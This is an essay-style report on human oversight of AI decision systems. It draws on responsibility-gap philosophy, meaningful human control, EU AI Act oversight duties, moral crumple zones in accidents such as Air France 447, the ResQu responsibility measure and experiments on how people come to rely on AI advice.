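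A second way to make checking worthwhile is to concentrate it on the tasks where the AI is weak. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary, firms benefit from an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know which tasks to check. On this point, the argument from incentives supports Lee and See's call for trust that is specific to each function.

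The fact-checking experiment also supports this view, since the best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the economist Alex Moehring suggests that firms should automate these cases and send the harder ones to people. This works only if the AI is seldom confident and wrong about something dangerous, because nobody would review a fault that the AI confidently classified as normal.

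### When fewer failures mean less harm

Even if people supervise a more reliable AI poorly, a plant manager might still prefer it, because poor supervision may not matter much when the AI hardly ever fails. In the model from Yin and colleagues, a worker who makes no effort still delivers correct outputs with probability 1 − p, which approaches 1 as the AI improves.

Expected harm is the number of outputs, multiplied by the AI's error rate, the share of errors the operator misses and the average loss from each missed error. Three invented cases show how the first part of the comparison can go:

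| AI and supervision | AI error rate | Errors the operator catches | Errors that get through per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI, careful checking | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| Much better AI, no checking | 0.1% | 0% | 1 |
| Somewhat better AI, weak checking | 4% | 20% | 32 |

The manager is right in the second case and wrong in the third. If an operator who used to catch 80% of errors stops catching any, the AI must make fewer than a fifth as many errors as before for the plant to end up with fewer uncaught errors. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that the outcome depends on how workers perceive the AI. Those who overrate a modest improvement may cut their effort by more than it justifies.

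The number of outputs and the loss per error can also change. A company pleased with the AI's record may use it for more reactors or riskier decisions. The remaining errors may also be worse than the old ones. If the vendor installs the same retrained model at 40 plants, one flaw can affect all of them in the same week, whereas 40 operators reading their own gauges would probably make different mistakes at different times.

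A count of the AI's errors also leaves out outages. If a network fault takes the AI offline, someone has to control a plant's reactor by hand, and an operator who has spent three years approving the AI's recommendations may have had little practice at that.

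## The view that a named person must answer for every decision

Even if an AI lets through only one error in a thousand, that error can kill someone. Many philosophers, lawyers and legislators hold that a person must then answer for the death. They would want a person in that role even if she seldom improved on the AI's choices, because they think an AI cannot answer for a decision.

### What the people harmed can ask for

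Suppose the AI in the chemical plant opens a valve by itself and a contractor dies. Even if the company pays compensation, his family can still ask who made that decision, why, and what will happen to that person.

An AI cannot answer for its decisions. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) describes a responsible person as someone who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or whom others may rightly resent, censure, thank or praise. An AI can generate an explanation, but the text may not reflect what drove its output, and the AI loses nothing if the explanation is false. It also has no property from which to pay compensation. The vendor can retrain it after an accident, but then the vendor is making amends, not the AI.

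Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers whether we could punish a machine by docking its wages, locking it up or destroying it. He argues that none of this would count as punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that meant we would owe it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. An army that built one to spare its soldiers would gain nothing, since it would have to care about the machine's death as well.

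Sparrow writes about war and thinks the least we owe an enemy is that someone accepts responsibility for killing him. The dead man's relatives are entitled to know who that person is and the reasons for the killing. Sparrow also makes the practical argument that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the people responsible. The first argument, which rests on respect for the person killed, is weaker in a chemical plant, where nobody chose the contractor as a target. The practical argument applies well there, because if nobody can identify who decided to let the AI open valves, it will be hard to get anyone to change that decision.

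The same concern applies to decisions that aren't lethal. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) complains that debates about oversight centre on the professional who uses the AI, when the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. A loan applicant, for example, needs someone at the bank who can hear her objection and change the outcome.

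### How a responsibility gap could arise

Matthias argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody deserves the blame. His argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, so she answers for what it does when it works as specified. The manufacturer answers when it does not.
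3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour, and it has to make mistakes in order to learn. The manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. The operator often cannot supervise it, because it has information she lacks or works too fast for her. One of Matthias's examples is the controlling computer of a nuclear power plant.
5. For some harms, therefore, neither the manufacturer nor the operator had enough control to deserve the blame.

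Matthias does not think society will give up such machines, so he expects the gap to widen. He also rejects the remedy of having an expert check every output. One of his cases is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. He points out that nobody would need the program if an expert were available to check each diagnosis. This is a clear case of AI dependence, and it means that a human check is hardest to provide where the team needs the AI most.

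The third step fits the chemical plant only partly. The vendor there retrains the model and can test each fixed version before delivering it. Matthias also argues that engineers cannot read what a neural network has learned and have to infer it from tests. But a manager who installs an AI that misses 1% of faults has still chosen to take that risk, even if he cannot say which faults it will miss. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible. This reply seems hasty, since we often blame people for taking known risks with other people's safety.

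Sparrow argues for the gap by ruling out each candidate for blame in turn. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may not be to blame if they warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. And if it learns from experience, blaming them for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending it into battle, as he would by ordering long-range artillery to fire, but if the weapon really chooses its own targets, he would be blamed for a choice he did not control. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because nobody can punish it.

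Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to bear responsibility. He concludes that using the weapons would be unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who took the blame. Sparrow thinks armies should not deploy them, whereas Matthias wants law and morality to deal with the gap.

One might object that we accept deaths in ordinary accidents for which nobody is to blame. Sparrow accepts this for individual accidents, but not for a way of fighting that typically leaves nobody responsible.

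He also accepts the artillery comparison for the weapons that existed when he wrote. An alarm system in a chemical plant is closer to those weapons than to his imagined bomber. But he thinks a version of the problem remains when a human has the last word. A fighter pilot may decide to fire based on icons that an AI has produced from radar data and marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear how far we can blame the pilot. The night operator is in much the same position when the only evidence she has time to read comes from the AI.

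Somebody could also volunteer to fill the responsibility gap. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for a machine's actions in advance. A plant director could do this for the AI. The contractor's family would then have someone to confront, and the director's consent would address part of Sparrow's worry about fairness. But the director would not learn how the system fails by accepting responsibility for it, so the arrangement may do little to prevent the accident.

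### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent the responsibility gap. Campaigners and diplomats were already using the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about weapons, but designers had no detailed theory of what it required. Having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person's task might be to press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

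Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt an account of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first test, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include the machine, which gives them two conditions.

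The first is *tracking*, which requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and with the facts that bear on those reasons. A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition. They describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

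The second is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The person may be in this position well before the harm, just as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash goes back to the decision to drink.

One person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders know they will answer for its use, but poor training has led them to overestimate what the weapon can do. This leaves a responsibility gap, even though everyone involved means well.

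Neither condition requires a human to approve each action. The system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and its behaviour may trace to a person who is not present when it acts. Meeting the conditions also does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because she has meaningful control over it.

### The two conditions in the control room

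In the chemical plant, the relevant reasons are to protect people from a rupture and, less urgently, to avoid needless shutdowns. The AI tracks them if it raises an alarm whenever pressure becomes dangerous and stays silent when a sensor has merely failed. If most of the faults in its training data happened during maintenance, it might have learned to recognise maintenance instead, as the classifier learned to recognise snow, and it would miss a fault when no maintenance was under way. The vendor could check this by testing it on such faults.

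On the night of the rupture, the AI failed this condition for one type of vessel because the retrained model no longer detected slow pressure rises in those vessels. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that changing a system's surroundings can restore control, just as improving the system can. They suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, the plant could have fitted those vessels with a pressure trip that worked independently of the AI.

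Tracing responsibility back leads past the operator to the manager. The operator knew she was answerable for the reactor's safety, but nobody had told her what the new model could no longer do. The vendor's engineers may have known the model's weaknesses and assumed that the plant would check for them. The manager knew that the model had missed two pressure rises and that the decision to keep using it was his. He meets both parts of the condition, so the account supports the judgement that he bears the moral blame.

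If the manager had not known about the missed rises, his responsibility would depend largely on whether he could have found out. The condition requires someone "in the position to understand", so ignorance would not excuse a manager who had left the vendor's test results unread. If the vendor had hidden the results, responsibility would trace back to the vendor. Operators and managers have a duty to check that a system will let them do their job, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

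The conditions are vague about how much the responsible person must understand and how reliably the system must track the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the relevant reasons and the required reliability both depend on the setting. Unless a regulator set a standard, a plant could therefore claim to meet the conditions after briefing the responsible person for an hour.

### What the EU AI Act requires

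The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts part of this view into law for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 mainly places duties on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds in those it can and identifies any that the user's organisation should put in place.

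These measures must enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when it makes recommendations
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop

Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

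The EU AI Act does not require a named person to answer for every decision. Someone must oversee the system, but Article 14 generally requires people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it only in remote biometric identification, where two people must do so. The Act places its duties on the provider and the deployer, who must equip the overseer. This fits the idea that designers and managers owe operators a workable job.

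None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Group of high-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Assessing a person's creditworthiness; safety components in electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
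| Products covered by the laws in Annex I | Safety components of medical devices or pressure equipment that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

The loan officer's AI would probably fall into the first group. The chemical plant's AI is harder to place, because chemical production is not among the uses in Annex III. It could fall into the second group as a safety component of pressure equipment. The Omnibus narrowed that term to exclude functions that only assist users or optimise performance. A tool that recommends emergency shutdowns looks like a safety component, but a vendor might describe a similar product as an efficiency aid. A component also counts if its failure would endanger people or property, which limits how much the vendor can gain from that description.

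Other changes soften the duties. A type of system on the market before the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The Commission may also limit Article 14 and other requirements for Annex I products if existing product law protects people equally well. Employers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

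### Decisions about people and decisions to use force

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put her case and contest the decision. These safeguards come close to giving a refused borrower the answer that Ji thinks she should be able to get.

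A bank cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox explains that regulators expect a reviewer who is allowed to reverse the decision and knows enough to assess everything relevant to it.

Weapons policy uses looser terms. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. In 2018, a group of government experts at the United Nations adopted the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. According to *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary published by the European Society of International Law, there is no international consensus beyond that principle.

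Some scholars require a human decision shortly before each attack, while others think it is enough for commanders to follow NATO's targeting procedures when they deploy an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who describe this disagreement, agree with the second group that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that commanders understand such weapons well enough for existing procedures to ensure that control.

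### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. His critique, summarised in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), draws on 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which restrict fully automated decisions or insist on human discretion. Green objects that there is little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. People miss the system's errors and override it when it is right, and training or confidence scores help inconsistently.

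The requirement can then legitimise a flawed system. A public agency that wants to use an unreliable risk score can point to a caseworker as the safeguard instead of defending the score itself, even if she almost never corrects an error. The people affected gain little protection, and the caseworker may become the moral crumple zone. Green argues that institutions should show that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on their oversight.

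Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but they point to studies in which operators did catch automated systems' errors. To make oversight effective, they say, the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. They argue that the first three are also the conditions for moral responsibility. An overseer who lacks any of those three cannot oversee effectively and does not deserve blame when oversight fails.

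This reply accepts much of Green's argument, since neither side would count a caseworker as a safeguard just because her name is on the file. But a definition helps only if someone checks that overseers meet it, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a deployer to measure how often its overseers catch the AI's errors. The World Economic Forum article comes closer to Green's test by calling for a demonstrated ability to override the system.

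The night operator might well fail such a test because she has only ten minutes and no evidence except the AI's. On Sterz and colleagues' account, she would not be morally responsible for missing an error, even if her job description said she was. The plant would have to change her job until she could pass, or name someone else to answer for the reactor, most plausibly the manager who decided to depend on the AI.

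## The view that responsibility should follow actual contribution

Suppose that after the reactor rupture described earlier, the plant dismisses the night operator because her job description made her answerable for the reactor. Her replacement gets the same screens, the same retrained model and no hourly gauge round, so the next slow pressure rise will also go unnoticed. Some researchers object that this kind of blame is unfair to the operator, who had almost no power to prevent the failure. They also object that it hides the causes, because a plant that has blamed the operator has little reason to look into the vendor's test results or the manager's decision to cut a post. They want responsibility to follow what each party actually contributed.

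### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes cases in which the nearest operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure over which she had limited control, while the technology keeps its good reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the driver, but here the operator's blame protects the technology.

Elish describes a problem broader than scapegoating. Companies present automation as safer than people and give it most of the control, but leave a person formally in charge. After an accident, "human error" usually refers to the operator's error, although the term could also cover errors by designers and managers. She cites Jerome Lederer, an aviation accident investigator who argued in 1974 for more exact categories, such as pilot error induced by the aircraft's design.

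Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At four in the morning, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and failed to close, so cooling water drained away. The backup pipes were useless because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier.

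The operators could see little of this. According to a fact sheet from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, instruments in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed, and no instrument showed how much water covered the core. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to explaining it by their actions alone. The pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down and had directed workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Yet within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error". Twenty years later, a journalist in a television documentary still said that the plant would have recovered on its own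 if the operators had left the pumps alone.

Elish also quotes the official inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. This line supports her less well than the headlines do, because the Commission had just explained that by "people-related problems" it also meant failures in the whole system that manufactures, operates and regulates nuclear plants. The Commission found that the operators' training was deficient.

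### Air France 447

Elish's second case is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot switched off and the flight computers changed to a mode that no longer prevented stalls. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. A little over four minutes after the sensors froze, the plane hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

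The cockpit made this mistake hard to discover. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose rose too far, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly, so they had had little of the manual practice that Bainbridge thought a person needs to take over.

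French investigators attributed the crash to several causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training and responses. American news reports led with the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". Further down, they mentioned that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

French courts have since disagreed about who should answer for the crash. In 2023 a lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. It found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The Paris appeal court convicted both companies on 21 May 2026. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the presiding judge criticised the lower court for ignoring the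 causal chain within which the pilots acted. The appeal court faulted Airbus for underestimating the sensor problem and failing to inform crews properly, and Air France for failing to train and inform its pilots. It held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" and said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them".

The judgment supports Elish's account of the causes, but also shows that blame does not always stay with the operators. It came 17 years after the crash and may not be final, since both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum. The father in that report wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time, but the case centred on the companies, and no individual has been held responsible for the deaths.

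The case also shows that "actual contribution" is ambiguous. The pilots put the plane into the stall, so in a causal sense they contributed a great deal. The court excused them because nobody had adequately prepared them for such a complex failure. That ruling fits the view that responsibility should follow contribution only if "contribution" means something closer to effective power, or what a person with that training, information and time could have changed.

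### A duty without the power to fulfil it

Douer and Meyer use the term *responsibility-authority double bind* for the position of an operator who is responsible for the reactor's safety but needs the manager's permission to shut it down. If she waited for permission, the vessel might rupture and she would be responsible, but if she shut it down without permission and the alarm was false, she would have broken the rules and the plant would lose days of production.

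Formal authority would not necessarily free her. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it. But Elish points out that certifiers consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Certification does not cover how well the pilot and the automation work together during the handover, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

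Elish does not expect moral crumple zones in every case, and thinks operators are most exposed to blame immediately after a highly publicised accident. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the press blamed the computer, inquiries had gone on for months and had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain.

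Her evidence is a handful of well-known accidents and their news coverage, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. She studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

Those who want a named person to be answerable could object that if responsibility follows contribution, it may be spread so thinly that nobody has much of it. For example, Elish reports that Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 in 1996 to illustrate "the problem of many hands", in which the sheer number of programmers and executives obscures the responsibility of key individuals. Elish's supporters could answer that blaming the technician would have obscured those individuals even more, though they would still need a way to estimate who contributed what.

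### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model estimates one part of an operator's actual contribution, her causal responsibility. If everything she does could be predicted from the AI's output, she would add nothing of her own. The less her actions can be predicted from that output, the larger her share of the responsibility.

The model measures unpredictability as *entropy*, written H, which is the average uncertainty about a result before anyone sees it. A certain result has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. For an operator who acts in a proportion p of cases and otherwise does nothing, the entropy of her action is

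H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If she acts half the time, this equals one bit, as for the coin. If she acts in one case out of 100, it is only 0.08 bits, because an observer who always guessed "no action" would nearly always be right.

Let X be the operator's action and Y the AI's output. Her causal responsibility is

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about her action for someone who cannot see the AI's output, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who can. A score of 0 means the AI's output completely determines what she does, and a score of 1 means it provides no information about what she will do.

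The numerator also equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), which is the joint uncertainty about the operator's action and the AI's output minus the uncertainty about the output alone. The preprint of Douer and Meyer's 2019 experimental paper misprints this as H(X,Y) − H(X), which would measure the uncertainty left about the AI's output once the operator's action is known.

This formula applies when an AI classifies and an operator decides. The general version replaces X with the system's final action and Y with everything the AI has gathered, concluded and selected, so the model can also cover systems in which the AI controls part of the final action.

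Suppose an AI raises an alarm in 10% of cases, and two operators respond to it differently:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Acts after an alarm | 90% | 60% |
| Acts after silence | 1% | 10% |
| Acts overall | 9.9% | 15% |
| H(X), in bits | 0.466 | 0.610 |
| H(X\|Y), in bits | 0.120 | 0.519 |
| Responsibility score | 0.26 | 0.85 |

For operator A, the remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits after an alarm and 0.081 bits after silence. Alarms make up a tenth of cases, so the average is 0.1 × 0.469 + 0.9 × 0.081, or 0.120 bits. Dividing this average by 0.466 gives 0.26.

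Knowing the AI's output leaves about a quarter of the uncertainty about A's actions and 85% of the uncertainty about B's. In 1,000 cases, A would depart from the AI's output 19 times and B 130 times. The scores would be the same whether those departures prevented accidents or caused them.

### What the model implies for a human in the loop

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a hypothetical weapon system that classifies each object it detects as a target or a non-target. The operator has her own evidence, such as an optical image where the machine uses electromagnetic signals, and always makes the final decision on whether to fire. The analysis assumed an ideal operator, who knows how good the machine is and gives its output the right weight. In the main example, 20% of the objects were targets, and the operator's decisions and the machine's classifications were based on the same values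 for hits and mistakes.

| Machine's sensitivity relative to the operator's | Operator's responsibility score |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 1 |
| Equal, both low | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Equal, both high | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| More than double | Below 0.2 |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

When the machine is much better than the operator, her share of responsibility is tiny even though she can always overrule it, because she would usually be wrong to do so. Her share is the same whether the weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she stops it, since the same information leads to the same decision. The analysis leaves out time, though, and an operator with two seconds to stop a weapon is worse off than one whose weapon waits for her approval.

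The operator's share of responsibility rises if her priorities are very different from those of the machine's designers. If the machine is three times as sensitive as she is, her share rises from under 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5 when the strength of evidence she requires before firing is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. She then relies less on its classifications, even though it is better at telling targets from non-targets.

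Douer and Meyer conclude that simplistic demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile". A person has a significant share of the responsibility only if she adds something the machine lacks, such as independent information or better choices of action. As machines improve, they argue, societies will have to choose between accepting fully autonomous systems and limiting automation. Keeping a person beside an ever more capable machine as a compromise might only satisfy a regulation. She could lose motivation or interfere too much to feel involved, and she could face legal liability and blame herself for outcomes she barely influenced.

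This conclusion assumes that meaningful human control requires the operator to have some causal responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also look for control among the people who designed and deployed the weapon, but ResQu does not score them. If an operator scores 0.26, the model attributes the rest to the automation without dividing it among the vendor, the manager who installed the system and anyone else involved.

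### Where the measure goes wrong

An operator who ignores the AI and tosses a coin to decide scores 1, the maximum. The score therefore measures how independent her actions are of the AI's output, regardless of how good her judgement is.

The score can also be low for an operator who judges very well without help. If she and the AI are both always right, they always agree and she scores 0, even if she never looks at its output. Douer and Meyer's proof that the score approaches 1 when the operator is far more capable than the AI does not account for agreement that arises because both are right. With the settings of their main example and an AI sensitivity of 3, a perfect operator who ignored the AI would score less than 0.4. Their warning about weak operators paired with strong AIs still holds, because those operators do follow the AI.

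Douer and Meyer partly answer the coin-toss problem, because the operator in their weapon analysis is rational and so departs from the machine only for good reason. Real operators may do so for bad reasons, so anyone who scores them should also report how often they are right.

Because the score is an average over many cases, it cannot be used to apportion responsibility for a single accident. Suppose operator A, who scores 0.26, dismisses a correct alarm and the reactor ruptures. Her score reflects her usual behavior, but in this case she went against the AI. Douer and Meyer intended the model for estimating an operator's average contribution in advance, while designers can still change the system.

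For past events, Douer and Meyer describe an older model by Chockler and Halpern, in which a person's share of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for her action to make the difference. Suppose a reactor keeps running unless at least two of three supervisors vote to shut it down, and all three vote to keep it running. One other vote would have to change before any supervisor's vote could decide the outcome, so each has a share of one half. Douer and Meyer consider this model of limited use for design because it needs a known set of actions and a known outcome.

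A harder case for the whole view is an operator who is at fault because she contributed nothing. She might approve every recommendation without looking, while a gauge beside her shows that the AI's sensor has failed. She would score 0, as would a colleague who had no gauge and could only follow the AI. If blame followed the score, neither would be blamed, even though she was negligent.

A defender of the model can answer by comparing two scores, as Douer and Meyer did in laboratory tests. The theoretical score is what an ideal operator would contribute in the job, and the measured score is what the real operator contributed. If the theoretical score is 0.5 and the measured score is 0.05, the operator relied on the AI far more than she should have, and the plant should ask why. If both are near zero, the plant gave her a job in which hardly anyone could have made a difference. This answer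 works, but it changes the view in the same way as the Air France judgment, because blame now depends on what she could have contributed.

Douer and Meyer acknowledge other limits. The model assumes that the operator and the AI behave consistently over time, but operators learn and vendors retrain their AI systems. It leaves out the time available for a decision, so it does not account for the night operator's ten minutes. The weapon analysis also assumes perfect rationality and accurate knowledge of the machine. A real plant may have too little data to estimate the probabilities.

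They suggest recalculating the score as behaviour changes and testing how much it varies under different assumptions. Rough inputs may be enough. If a plant's managers know only that the AI is more than twice as sensitive as the operators, they can expect the operators' share to be small, provided the model's other assumptions roughly hold.

### The factual questions that divide the four views

The four views differ partly over values, and no experiment can settle whether we owe a dead contractor's family a person who will answer for the decision. But the views also rest on different assumptions about how operators and observers behave, which researchers can test.

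| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can information, training or experience correct an operator's reliance? | Plants should teach operators where the AI succeeds and fails. | Plants should change the operator's job or remove the need for her to supervise. |
| Do operators catch the AI's errors often enough to matter? | Human approval protects people. | Approval gives false reassurance and exposes the operator to blame. |
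| Do observers give operators more blame, or less credit, than their influence warrants? | Naming an operator in advance may create a moral crumple zone. | Naming an operator carries less risk of unfairness. |
| Does holding operators accountable make them more careful? | A named person can help prevent harm as well as answer for it. | Prevention has to come from designers and managers. |

The answers may not all support one view. For example, accountability could make an operator check more alarms without making her better at recognising the false ones. She would then take longer over each decision and might reject more of the AI's correct advice.

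## How reliance grows with use, and whether explanations and prompts correct it

If the calibration view is right, an operator's reliance should improve as she watches the AI work, and a good explanation or a well-timed prompt should speed this up. Researchers have tested both predictions, but mostly in sessions of an hour or two with people new to the system.

### Aversion and appreciation

Two well-known results about first encounters seem to contradict each other. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) reported "algorithm aversion". Their participants forecast outcomes, such as how well business school applicants would do, and chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the person.

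Logg and colleagues (2019) reported "algorithm appreciation". Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised their estimate. They moved further towards the same advice if they believed it came from an algorithm than if they believed it came from other people. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

Participants in the aversion experiments saw the algorithm make mistakes and then had to choose whether to rely on it entirely or not at all, whereas those in the appreciation experiments did not learn whether the advice was any good and could move their own answers part of the way towards it. The same operator could therefore show both reactions. She might give a new alarm system more weight than a colleague's hunch in her first week, then want to switch it off after its first obvious mistake.

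### Early errors and later experience

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later advice. One team reacted this way in a quiz tournament run by Gor and colleagues, where players knew the AI agents only by nickname and so couldn't judge them by reputation. After hearing the opening of a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent for the rest of the game.

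Most decisions to mute an agent came too late, so over-reliance was the more common error in this part of the game. Under-reliance was the larger error when it happened. The 18% of decisions that came too early were early by an average of 9.8 questions in a game of 20.

Once muted, an agent had little chance in that game to regain the team's trust in its solo answers. But teams chose their agents afresh before each round, and their choices roughly followed the agents' performance. The rank correlation was 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 online, although each figure covers only eight agents and the online one could be due to chance. The teams evidently learned which agents were good, but the correlations do not show whether an agent that had failed badly could recover its standing.

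When teams answered first and then saw suggestions from two agents, the balance of errors reversed, and under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. Across 1,440 such decisions, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an agent's correct one, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion 1.7% of the time. Much of the under-reliance arose when one agent repeated the team's mistake, in which case teams failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Teams got better with practice at choosing between agents that disagreed, and the share of cases in which they picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds.

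Under-reliance also occurs among professionals. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although the same shadow on a scan could mislead both.

### When the advice arrives

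The timing of advice may also affect reliance. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had 17 participants watch the ground from a simulated drone in virtual reality. As each object came into view, a coloured marker showed whether the AI classified it as a target, and the participant had 2.5 seconds to decide. Each participant worked with a fast, less accurate AI and a slower, more accurate one. Some of the markers were deliberately false.

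| AI's cue | Participants' accuracy with the fast AI | Participants' accuracy with the slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| False | 50.2% | 61.1% |

Baker and colleagues attribute the 50.2% to "blind compliance" with an instant cue, and think a delayed cue let people form their own impression first. "Blind compliance" is too strong, because anyone who followed every false cue would have got none of those trials right, whereas participants resisted about half of the false cues. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of speed from that of accuracy, because the slow AI was more accurate and people may have judged its cues differently for that reason.

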